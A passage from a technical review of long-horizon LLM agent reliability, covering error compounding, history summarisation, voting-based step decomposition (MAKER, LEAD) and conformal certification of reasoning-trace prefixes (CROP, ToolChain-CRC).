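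### Khanal and colleagues: is the decline faster than geometric?

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, with 23,392 runs in total. They claim that reliability falls faster than the product rule predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. They treat long tasks as about four times the length of short ones, so the product rule predicts a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, on long tasks. The model succeeded on 22.2% of them.

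The averages over all ten models do not support the claim. Mean success was 76.3% on short tasks, and 0.763^4 is about 34%. The observed mean on long tasks was 50.5%, far above that. However, raising an average to the fourth power exaggerates the gap when some models are very good and others very bad. A fairer test is to make the prediction for each model:

| Model | Short tasks | Predicted at four times the length | Observed on long tasks |
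| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 43% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31% | 37.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 30% | 62.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
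| Mean | 76.3% | 46% | 50.5% |

Only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air fall below their predictions, and GLM-4.5 Air by less than its margin of error. The claim has more support on medium tasks, which the paper treats as twice as long as short ones. Six models fall below their predictions on these tasks, and mean success is 59.8%, slightly under the predicted 62%. After that the decline slows. Mean success on very long tasks is 52.1%, a little higher than on long ones. The product rule predicts 29% if very long tasks are eight times as long as short ones.

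The multiples of two and four are guesses. Khanal and colleagues sorted tasks by how long they expected people to take, with short tasks taking up to 5 minutes and long ones 30 to 120 minutes. By that measure, long tasks are at least six times as long as short ones, which would lower the predictions further and widen the gap between them and the better observed results. But human time is as poor a guide to the number of steps here as it is in METR's data. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for programming tasks of the same length. Partial-credit scores for programming fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while scores for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

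Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed extra decline to clustered errors, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But clustering alone would raise the success rate, as in Lin and colleagues' coin-toss example. Khanal and colleagues also point out that the share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. This rise seems to come more from harder tasks than from errors adding up. The software also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, a limit that long tasks are more likely to hit.

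### What the model needs to remember

The two experiments on shortening the history seem to contradict each other. Sinha and colleagues limited Gemma3 12B's context to its most recent turns, and the model stayed accurate for longer when they kept fewer turns. In Mittal's study, shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer.

The dictionary stays the same, so the latest total and the next word are enough to compute the next running sum. Older turns add nothing useful and may contain errors that the model would imitate, so dropping them reduces new errors. The latest total stays in the window, though, and if it is already wrong, dropping older turns won't correct it.

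Mittal's tasks need more of the history, because an account balance may have last changed 20 steps ago, and the variable that matters may have been set before a long series of distractors. The shortened version carried the current state forward, but when that record was wrong or incomplete, the model could check the original operations only if it had the full history.

This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it. String editing needs only the current string, much as the running sum needs only the current total, so a short history should do little harm on that task. Mittal gives a single slope for all three tasks, so we can't tell whether the harm was concentrated in the other two. A third version of Mittal's experiment put all the operations into one message. Success started lower but fell with length at about the same rate as in the ordinary version, so splitting the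 operations across turns probably didn't cause the long runs to fail.

### Automatic summaries

When a long-running agent's history gets too long, a language model often summarizes it, and the agent continues from the summary instead of a simple window. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this loses in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had one of twelve models shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then resumed with the summary and the work as it stood when the run stopped.

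On average it finished 56.7% of the tasks. With the best summariser, Claude Opus 5, it finished 68.5%. Part of the loss may come from a strict limit on actions, since the agent could take no more than the original run had left. The effect of a later cut was opposite for web search and for programming:

| Success after the cut | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search, with summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
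| Programming, with summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Programming, edited files but no history | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Programming, original files and no history | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |

A search agent's findings exist only in its history, so a later summary can lose more of them. A programming agent's progress, however, is in the files. An agent that continued from the edited files without any record of what it had done still succeeded in 58% to 72% of cases. Adding a summary made no difference at the earliest cut but added about 14 points later, probably because by then the agent had made decisions and rejected ideas that the files did not record. The last row shows a cold restart, which does worse with a later cut, presumably because the agent has fewer actions left to redo the work.

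When a summary left something out, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of actions. The agent also tended to stop too early if the summary presented a tentative finding as settled. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 summary prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps, which leaves the agent unable to tell the summariser's plans from facts established by the environment.

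Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *You don't need long context*. When they summarised the history often enough to keep it short, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy on a wide range of long tasks. On programming tasks, performance did not collapse even when the agent took only one action between summaries.

The amount of compression may account for much of the difference. Belcak and colleagues count histories of roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens as short. In the programming tasks of Chen and colleagues, a complete run averaged 8,800 tokens, and the part that the summariser had to cut to a tenth of its length averaged 2,300 to 5,500. A "short" history in the first study could hold several complete runs from the second. Belcak and colleagues also stored long documents where the agent could reopen them, so leaving something out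 of a summary does less harm. Their result is probably closer to how people use agents, and CompAct-Bench is a harsher test of what a summary can preserve.

The problem remains even when an agent can look things up again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated summaries with the model MiniMax-M3 in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps whose data an agent can query at any time. Success fell as the space allowed for the history shrank, and it fell more on longer tasks. The agent solved some tasks reliably with the full history but only on some attempts with the summaries.

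Keeping the latest turns worked as well as summarising, or slightly better, with room for 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens. Summaries did clearly better only at the tightest limit, with 72.8% success against 42.2%. A summary can keep the facts and still leave an agent unsure how far through the task it is. Right after a summary, agents made more actions that the apps rejected, and then repeated more of their earlier calls. They also had trouble recognising that they had finished. At points where the original run was about to end, with room for 2,000 tokens, the agent stopped in 44.6% of samples with a summary and 77.2% with the latest turns.

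A simpler method for programming agents is to hide old tool outputs and keep the agent's reasoning and actions. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) reports that this was as efficient as summaries written by a model. An agent can usually reopen a file or rerun a test, but it can't easily recover its reasons for rejecting an approach.

Adding a second record on top of the full history can make agents worse. Khanal and colleagues gave their agents a notepad whose contents appeared in the prompt at every turn. On long and very long tasks, it made six of the ten models worse and made little difference to the other four. They blame the extra steps and the space the notes took up. The added text may also have done harm directly, since Serval's counter broke whenever extra text came before each record.

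Summarising can also fail because of a simple configuration error. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which a mismatch between two length settings caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary to fail. The system used a short fragment of the history instead, so the agents repeated finished work and the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns. Someone who looked only at run length might have concluded that the agents had become less efficient.

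### Correcting a mistake in the history

If errors in the history cause more errors, editing them out can help. In the running-sum task, a corrected history was better and had no downside, because nothing existed outside the text. But an agent's mistake may also have changed a file or a database, and editing the history doesn't undo that change.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used a planning task in which an agent fills slots in a grid. They froze runs at 319 points where the agent had entered a wrong value, and let another model continue. In one version, they left the error in the history and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value. The new model got 66% of the next few slots right, compared with 51% when a note of the same length contained no information. In another version, they rewrote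 the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. This lowered the score to 44%, from 50% with the unedited history.

Both edits showed the model the right value, but only the note indicated that something still needed fixing. The edits also differed in where the value appeared and who seemed to have written it, so the false claim of success may not explain the whole gap. A second experiment, in AppWorld, isolates the mismatch better. The researchers independently varied whether the history reported a database update as successful and whether the update was actually present. When the update was missing, task completion was 28% after a false report of success and 45% after an accurate report of failure. When the update was present, completion was 49% after an accurate report of success and 38% after a false report of failure.

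## A million steps without an error: splitting the task and voting

A model that never sees its earlier steps can't imitate the mistakes in them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that gives every step to new model calls and takes a vote on their answers. It solved a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, using a small model that got about one move in 450 wrong. The method works well against random errors, but it can't fix a step that the model usually gets wrong, and it needs a task that divides into steps small enough to vote on.

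### One move per call

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. Each added disk doubles the length of the solution, so 10 disks take 1,023 moves and 20 take just over a million.

Models that write out the whole solution fail long before that. In *Lost in Context* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 96% of puzzles with 6 disks, 55% with 8, 16% with 10 and 2% with 12. Under the product rule, these figures correspond to error rates between 0.06% and 0.23% per move, and the rate does not rise steadily as the puzzles get longer. A small chance of error on each move is therefore enough to explain the falling success rate. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reached the same conclusion using a version of the puzzle with randomly relabelled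 disks.

Each call in MAKER receives the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, which the software copies into the next prompt. Nothing else carries over, so there is no history of earlier errors to cause self-conditioning. But a wrong position would affect every later call, so each answer has to be checked before the next step uses it.

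### Voting until one answer leads by k

MAKER samples answers to the same prompt until one has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

To see how well this works, suppose that each vote is correct with probability p and that all the wrong votes agree with each other. This is the worst case, because wrong answers that differ would split their votes. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. If every vote in it is swapped, the result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original contains k more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1-p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every winning sequence, so it also gives the odds that the correct answer wins the vote. Therefore

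chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1-p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power s gives the chance of completing s steps without an error. Setting that equal to a target t and solving for k gives

k = ln(t^(-1/s) - 1) / ln((1-p)/p)

rounded up to a whole number. For a 95% chance of success on a long task, this is close to (ln s + 3) / ln(p/(1-p)), so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

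Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. On a random sample of 10,000 moves, its error rate was 0.22%. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives k = 2.75, so they required a lead of three votes.

| Required lead | Expected wrong moves in the whole puzzle | Chance of no errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no voting) | 2,307 | practically zero |
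| 2 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.011 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.00002 | 99.998% |

Without voting, this model would have an even chance of getting through about 315 moves. Requiring a lead of one more vote lets it complete a run about 450 times as long with the same chance of success. At the 95% target, a lead of three votes is enough for 4.8 million steps, and a lead of four is enough for about 2 billion. In terms of the earlier formula for repair, voting with a lead of three fixes all but about one error in 200,000.

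### What it costs

Each vote widens the correct answer's lead by one with probability p and otherwise narrows it by one, an average gain of 2p - 1. Reaching a lead of k therefore takes about k/(2p - 1) votes. If one answer costs c, then

total cost ≈ c × s × k / (2p - 1)

Since k grows with ln s, the total grows in proportion to s ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps. For gpt-4.1-mini this comes to 3.01 votes per move, or about 3.2 million answers. Meyerson and colleagues projected a cost of about $3,500. They made the same calculation for other models:

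| Model | Error rate per move | Required lead | Projected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none suffices | – |

The cheapest option was gpt-oss-20b, even though it made errors 16 times as often as gpt-4.1-mini. But Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini because its online service was more reliable, which matters when a run needs millions of calls.

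The cost formula also shows why each call makes only one move. If a call makes m moves, its vote is useful only when nearly all of them are right, and the cost rises by a factor of 1/p^(m-1), where p is the chance that a move is right. For a model that gets 10% of moves wrong, ten moves per call would cost 2.6 times as much as one, and fifty would cost about 175 times as much. With an error rate of 0.22%, ten moves per call would add only about 2%. So by this formula, an accurate model doesn't need to split the task so finely, as long as its error rate stays the same within a call.

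### Throwing out suspicious answers

MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted and samples another. This is about the smallest cut possible, because it removes a single output before anything depends on it. *Beyond Fluency* proposed a similar gate but did not test it.

Meyerson and colleagues reasoned that a long or malformed answer to such a simple prompt is a sign of confusion. At step 539,011, for example, the model overlooked the smallest disk on top of disk 2. It concluded that three moves were legal, when there should have been only one under the strategy, and repeated its reasoning until it ran out of tokens. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones.

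Long answers were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate, and the required lead stayed at three. The rule had more effect on moves where the model tended to repeat a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been at most one or two such moves in the whole puzzle. There were many more when they accepted long answers and had software repair badly formatted ones, and fewer when they discarded both kinds. They don't report a full run without the rule, so it is unclear whether MAKER would have failed without it.

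The rule checks some aspects of correctness as well as format. The parser printed in the paper rejects any position that does not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, and such a position is always wrong. Part of the benefit therefore comes from a check written by someone who knew the puzzle.

Some repeated errors got through anyway. Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other step. In the wrong answers, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be the top of its peg, when the top disk was disk 2. Two of the printed answers make the same wrong move but write the new position differently, so they counted as separate candidates. This split the votes for the wrong move, and the correct answer eventually won.

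### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

Voting helps on a step only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, and one step where it isn't is enough to ruin a run. Suppose the model gets a step right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the correct answer wins only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further.

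In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers in a single row must switch sides by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n+1)² - 1 moves. As in MAKER, each call received the strategy and the current position and made one move. The last column shows their method, LEAD.

| Model | Moves | One call per move | With voting (lead of 3) | LEAD |
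| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle of 288 moves but never solved the one of 255 moves. Success depends on whether a puzzle contains a move that the model gets wrong more than half the time, and the puzzle's length has little effect. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move, so voting could correct all the errors.

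The comparison may be unfair to MAKER, however, because Pushkin and Abbé did not discard suspicious answers. They doubt that discarding them would catch errors the model makes consistently. But when they examined the hardest moves, the main error was to drop or add a checker in a long block of one colour, which leaves a board of the wrong length. Software could reject those boards by counting, just as MAKER's parser counts disks. Their doubt is more justified for tasks where a wrong answer looks just like a right one. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) leaves such cases out, because its theory covers missing answers and assumes that the rest are correct.

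LEAD handles hard moves by having the model work on a slightly longer stretch of the run. The software first samples several answers for a single move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it samples sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. It drops any sequence that contradicts a move already made and counts the rest as votes on the current move.

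This works because a move can be hard only when the model starts with it. On the hardest move of the 255-move puzzle, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. One move per call is therefore too fine a division for this puzzle, even though the current position contains all the information the model needs. The extra reliability takes many more tokens. For o4-mini on 195 moves, LEAD used 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. For GPT-5.2 on 323 moves, it used about 21 times as many as voting, partly because Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of first-round votes.

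### Less tidy tasks

A short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly using very little compute. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to test reliability over many steps. They distinguish carrying out a plan (execution) from coming up with one (insight), and they tested only execution. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, also describes MAKER as executing a known plan.

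They argue that much of what large organisations do is execution, in fields such as logistics, health care and public administration, where one mistake can spoil a long process. Small models could do most of this work. Each call would receive little information and affect very little, so people could audit and restrict it more easily than a single powerful agent.

The argument is plausible for steps that need a language model but still have a definite answer, such as finding the due date on an invoice. If a step follows an exact rule, ordinary code is cheaper and more reliable. Steps such as writing a paragraph or designing software have many good answers, so few votes will match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to check whether two answers mean the same thing, but that check can also be wrong.

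They began to extend the method to tasks without a given plan by having models split the tasks themselves. Some model calls propose ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats up to five levels deep. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six digits, better than the same model working alone. The model had to find the steps, but every problem still had one right answer and required little information to be passed between steps.

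In messier work, the state is often the hardest part to pass on. The position of 20 disks fits on one line and contains everything that matters about the earlier moves. A research or programming agent would have to write a summary, and summaries leave out details. If a summary omitted something essential only once in 100,000 handoffs, this would still happen about ten times in a run of a million steps. Voting on the next step wouldn't help, because every voter would read the same incomplete summary.

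Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured this trade-off on a somewhat more realistic task, reconciling a financial ledger in which some entries depend on much earlier ones. They compared a single agent with a chain of agents that each handled five steps and wrote a note for the next. They calculated from the single agent's decline in accuracy and the loss at each handoff that splitting would improve accuracy beyond 10 steps. The chain was more accurate at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions. They used one model and one task, and did not test runs short enough to show where the advantage begins. The results support dividing long work, but only for runs of up to 100 steps, far short of a million.

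How well the task is divided also seems to matter a great deal. Jwalapuram and colleagues, cited by Anchan and Sen, compared six systems that organise teams of agents automatically. On nearly every task, these systems did worse than sampling several complete answers and taking the most common one. But on one task with a lot of context, a division designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

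*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) points out that splitting a task moves effort from the model to the surrounding software, which people have to build and maintain. One of the tasks it measured, labelling, could not be split at all.

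## Keeping the sound start of a reasoning trace

MAKER checks every step before the next one uses it. Most reasoning traces come from a single pass without such checks. When the final answer is wrong, the early steps are often still right. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents CROP, a method that tries to keep those steps. It cuts a finished trace at the first step that looks too risky, and it limits how often the part it keeps contains an error. On faulty traces, showing the kept part to other models helped them find the right answer if the cut came at or before the first error, but a later cut was worse than showing them no trace. The limit on errors is an average over all traces, and it protects faulty traces much less than it seems to.

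### Where the cut falls

CROP needs a risk score for each step. The score can come from any source, such as a process reward model, which is a model trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. CROP reads the trace from the beginning and keeps every step until one scores above a threshold λ:

steps kept = the largest m for which the scores of steps 1 to m are all at most λ

It withholds the rest, which a person or another model can then review or redo.

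One of the paper's examples is a word problem about Pokemon cards. James has 30 fire cards, 20 grass cards and 40 water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the question is how likely a random card is to be a water card. The trace starts by computing the original total, 90, and the remaining water cards, 32. The third step gives the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, which leaves out the 8 lost cards, and the final answer is 31%. The first two steps scored below the threshold of 0.156 and the third scored 0.473, so CROP kept the first two. A model that continued from there got the right total, 96, and the right answer, 33%.

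Several steps after the mistake had low scores. The division of 32 by 104 scored 0.023 and the final answer scored 0.000, presumably because both follow correctly from the wrong total. A rule that kept every low-scoring step would therefore have kept the wrong answer.

The scores are not probabilities of error, so the threshold has to be set from data. In another example, from a set of arithmetic problems, the threshold was 0.995, and CROP kept a correct step that scored 0.959.

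### Setting the threshold

To set it, someone labels the errors in n calibration traces. For any value of λ, CROP gives a trace a loss of 1 if the part it would keep contains at least one labelled error, and 0 otherwise. Cheung and colleagues call a prefix with an error in it contaminated. CROP then chooses the largest λ for which

(1 + number of contaminated prefixes) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target, such as 5%. With 99 calibration traces and a 5% target, four contaminated prefixes are acceptable, since (1 + 4)/100 is exactly 5%. A fifth would raise it to 6%. The extra 1 makes the rule slightly stricter than a plain average. With 100 traces, for example, a plain average would allow five contaminated prefixes, but CROP still allows only four. With 19 traces it allows none, and with fewer than 19 it can't meet a 5% target except by keeping nothing. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*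 (2026) uses the same rule to decide whether to submit whole answers, and expresses it as a count: multiply α by n + 1, round down and subtract one.

The rule works because raising the threshold λ never lowers the loss. A higher λ never shortens the prefix, so an error already inside it stays there, and each trace switches from clean to contaminated at most once as λ increases. Conformal risk control, the general statistical method behind CROP, relies on the loss never falling as λ rises.

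Suppose a new trace comes from the same source as the 99 calibration traces, so that any order of the 100 is equally likely. We can rank all 100 by the value of λ at which each becomes contaminated. At the chosen λ, at most four calibration traces are contaminated, so the new trace can be contaminated only if it ranks among the first five. The chance of that is at most 5 in 100. The extra 1 in the formula counts the new trace.

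This argument requires only that the traces be interchangeable as wholes. It holds even if the scores are poor, and it lets the steps within a trace depend on each other in any way, which the product rule p^n doesn't allow.

### How much of a trace survives

Cheung and colleagues tested CROP on six sets of reasoning traces with labelled steps. They used 60% of the traces to train the scoring models that needed training, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for testing, and repeated this with 10 or 20 random splits. The table shows the results for a 5% target, using the scoring method they chose for each dataset. All of these methods used a process reward model, and most combined it with other features of the trace.

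| Dataset | Steps with an error | Prefixes contaminated | Share of trace kept | Share kept with random scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 3.4% | 4.3% | 97.2% | 62.0% |
| PRM800K | 4.2% | 4.6% | 89.5% | 20.5% |
| GSM8K | 7.3% | 5.1% | 81.6% | 27.2% |
| ProcessBench | 6.6% | 4.5% | 46.7% | 9.8% |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.6% | 5.1% | 28.1% | 2.5% |
| PRMBench | 15.9% | 5.0% | 21.8% | 8.7% |

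Contamination was close to 5% in every case, including 4.3% to 5.4% with random scores, which contain no information about where the errors are. Better scores let CROP keep more of the trace, but they don't strengthen the guarantee.

The usual measure of a scoring method is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong step scores higher than a random correct one. AUROC is a poor guide to how much of a trace CROP will keep, because a single early false alarm makes CROP discard that step and everything after it. Suppose a trace has two correct steps followed by an error. One method scores the steps 0.7, 0 and 0.8, and another scores them 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Both rank the error highest, so both have a perfect AUROC of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the first method keeps nothing and the second keeps both correct steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding other features to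 the process reward model raised AUROC from 0.87 to 0.88 but cut the share of the trace kept from 82% to 63%.

### Cutting too early and too late

Cheung and colleagues measure two ways that CROP can cut a trace in the wrong place. Over-withholding is the share of the trace's length that CROP discards even though it is sound work from before the first error. Overshoot is the share that it keeps from the first error onwards.

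CROP kept more steps than an all-or-nothing rule that used the same scores and the same 5% target but had to accept or reject each trace whole. On Arithmetic, CROP kept 97.2% of the steps and the all-or-nothing rule kept 95.8%. The combined error, which counts both overshoot and discarded sound work, was 2.3% of the trace for CROP and 4.5% for the other rule. Overshoot was 1.7% for CROP and 2.1% for the other rule, so most of the gain came from discarding less of the sound work. On GSM8K, CROP kept 81.6% of the steps against 77.9%, and the combined error was 11.7% against 15.9%.

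These gains are modest, partly because only 402 of the 2,819 traces in the two datasets contain any error. They also depend on the target. With a 2.5% target, the two rules did not differ reliably on GSM8K. With a 10% target, both kept every Arithmetic trace in full, because only 8.3% of those traces contain an error.

The next test checked whether a cut trace helps another model solve the problem. Four small models received each problem with no trace, the full trace, whatever the all-or-nothing rule accepted, or the prefix from CROP. The figures are percentages of correct final answers.

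| Dataset | Model | Question only | Full trace | All or nothing | CROP prefix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Gemma 4 E4B | 80.5 | 79.9 | 83.4 | 88.7 |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2.5 7B | 85.5 | 90.8 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Arithmetic | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 63.9 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 85.0 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7 | 87.3 | 90.5 | 89.4 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 4 E4B | 82.3 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
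| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 70.0 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 87.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 73.9 |

CROP did best in five of the eight settings, by between one and six points, and lost by about a point or less in the other three. Most of the original traces were correct, so these figures largely reflect whether a model spoils a correct solution. Of the Arithmetic problems that the original trace had solved, Llama got 24.1% wrong when given only the question and 5.1% wrong when given the prefix. It did better without any trace on problems the original had got wrong, solving 47.4% of them, against 23.5% with the prefix.

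A model can repeat a mistake that a similar model made, even when it is given only the correct steps that came before. A Llama model wrote the original traces, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated their mistakes after CROP had removed them. In one problem, Becca has 12 more cards than Smendrick, who has three times as many as PJ. The trace correctly found that PJ has 47 cards, but then computed 3 × 47 + 12 as 147 instead of 153. CROP kept the 14 correct steps and removed the faulty sum, but Llama continued from those steps and wrote 147 again. When given only the question, it answered 153.

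Comparing CROP with giving the model only the question probably overstates CROP's benefit, because the models had very few tokens in which to answer. In all four examples of success that Cheung and colleagues print, the model without a trace failed after hitting a limit of 160 or 192 tokens. A prefix saves tokens because part of the work is already done. With a higher limit, the model without a trace would probably have answered some of these questions correctly.

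A further analysis covers only traces with a wrong answer and at least one labelled error, and groups them by where CROP made its cut. Each entry is the model's accuracy with the CROP prefix minus its accuracy with the other input, in percentage points, with a 95% margin.

| Where CROP cut | Against question only | Against full trace | Against all or nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the last sound step | +5.7 ± 2.5 | +21.9 ± 3.3 | +9.0 ± 2.9 |
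| Exactly before the first error | +5.9 ± 2.3 | +20.3 ± 1.8 | +8.7 ± 2.0 |
| After the first error | −20.1 ± 3.0 | −1.4 ± 2.3 | −4.3 ± 2.4 |

Cutting too early worked almost as well as cutting in exactly the right place, and both beat the full trace by about 20 points. When the cut came too late, the models did 20 points worse than with no trace, and about as badly as with the full trace. Removing most of a faulty trace therefore helps little if the first error is still there. A late cut was also worse than an early one in the simple model of a 100-step task.

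But the three rows contain different traces, so they don't show what would have happened if CROP had cut the same trace earlier. CROP cuts too late when the scoring model misses the error. The errors it misses may be the more convincing ones, which the repair model would also be more likely to accept.

### What the 5% leaves out

The 5% target applies to all traces, including error-free ones, whose prefixes can never be contaminated. On Arithmetic, 8.3% of traces contain an error and 4.3% of the prefixes CROP kept do, so it kept an error in about half of the faulty traces. For Arithmetic and GSM8K together, contamination among faulty traces was 30% to 38%, depending on whether the first error came early, in the middle or late. Someone who already knows the answer is wrong should expect a risk of this size. They could lower the risk to 5% by calibrating on faulty traces only, but CROP would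 then keep less of each trace.

Contamination also varies with length and difficulty. It was 9.7% in traces of ten or more steps and 7.3% on the hardest Arithmetic problems. Shorter traces and easier problems bring the average down. With enough labelled traces, one could set a separate threshold for each group, provided the groups are defined by something known in advance, such as length.

Future traces also have to resemble the calibration traces. When Cheung and colleagues trained and calibrated on Arithmetic and then tested on GSM8K, contamination rose to 14.8%. It stayed at 5.1% when they swapped the two datasets, but nothing guaranteed that result. A new model, a new prompt or a different kind of question could require new calibration.

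CROP also inherits any mistakes in the labels. A stronger language model labelled the GSM8K traces, and the source of these labels gives no error rate from a human audit. If the labeller missed an error, CROP counts a prefix containing it as clean. CROP also works only on finished traces, and some of its scoring methods use the trace's total length, so it can't decide when to stop a run in progress.

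Labelling steps takes a lot of work. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested a signal of reliability that needs no labels, which is whether a model reaches the same answer again after its trace is cut three quarters of the way through and it rewrites the rest. On a set of difficult science problems, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, repeated its first answer 66% of the time when that answer was right and 22% of the time when it was wrong. Right answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and test, by 7 to 60 percentage points. The signal helps in choosing between complete answers, but it doesn't guarantee that an answer is right or show where a trace went wrong.

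### Guarantees for whole tool-using runs

Several papers from 2026 apply similar guarantees to agents that use tools. The simplest approach treats a whole run as one calibration example. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, score each step of a run between 0 and 1 and combine the scores into

run score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

If the score is below a threshold, the system accepts the run. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by declining to answer or asking a person. The threshold comes from the same rule as in CROP, including the extra 1. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run in which any step failed. Each run counts as one example, so the steps within it can depend on each other.

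The run score has the same form as the product rule, so it rises with length even if no single step looks bad. Fifty steps that each score 0.02 give a run score of 0.64. The rule also keeps or discards each run as a whole, so one late mistake in a long run means losing all the sound work before it.

The guarantee limits the share of all runs that are both accepted and faulty. It doesn't limit the failure rate among accepted runs, which is what a user who receives an answer would want to know. Opoku and Banahene tested an agent that looked up passages and sometimes counted things with a tool, and they made the tasks harder after calibration. With a target of 8%, 5.5% of all runs were both accepted and faulty. But the system intervened in 86.4% of runs and accepted only 13.6%, so about 40% of the accepted runs were faulty.

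That test used scripted tools and no commercial language model. The standard guarantee didn't cover the test, because the tasks had changed since calibration. Opoku and Banahene offer a version for changing conditions, but it assumes that runs with similar measured features have similar risks. A new kind of tool failure that those features don't capture would break that assumption.

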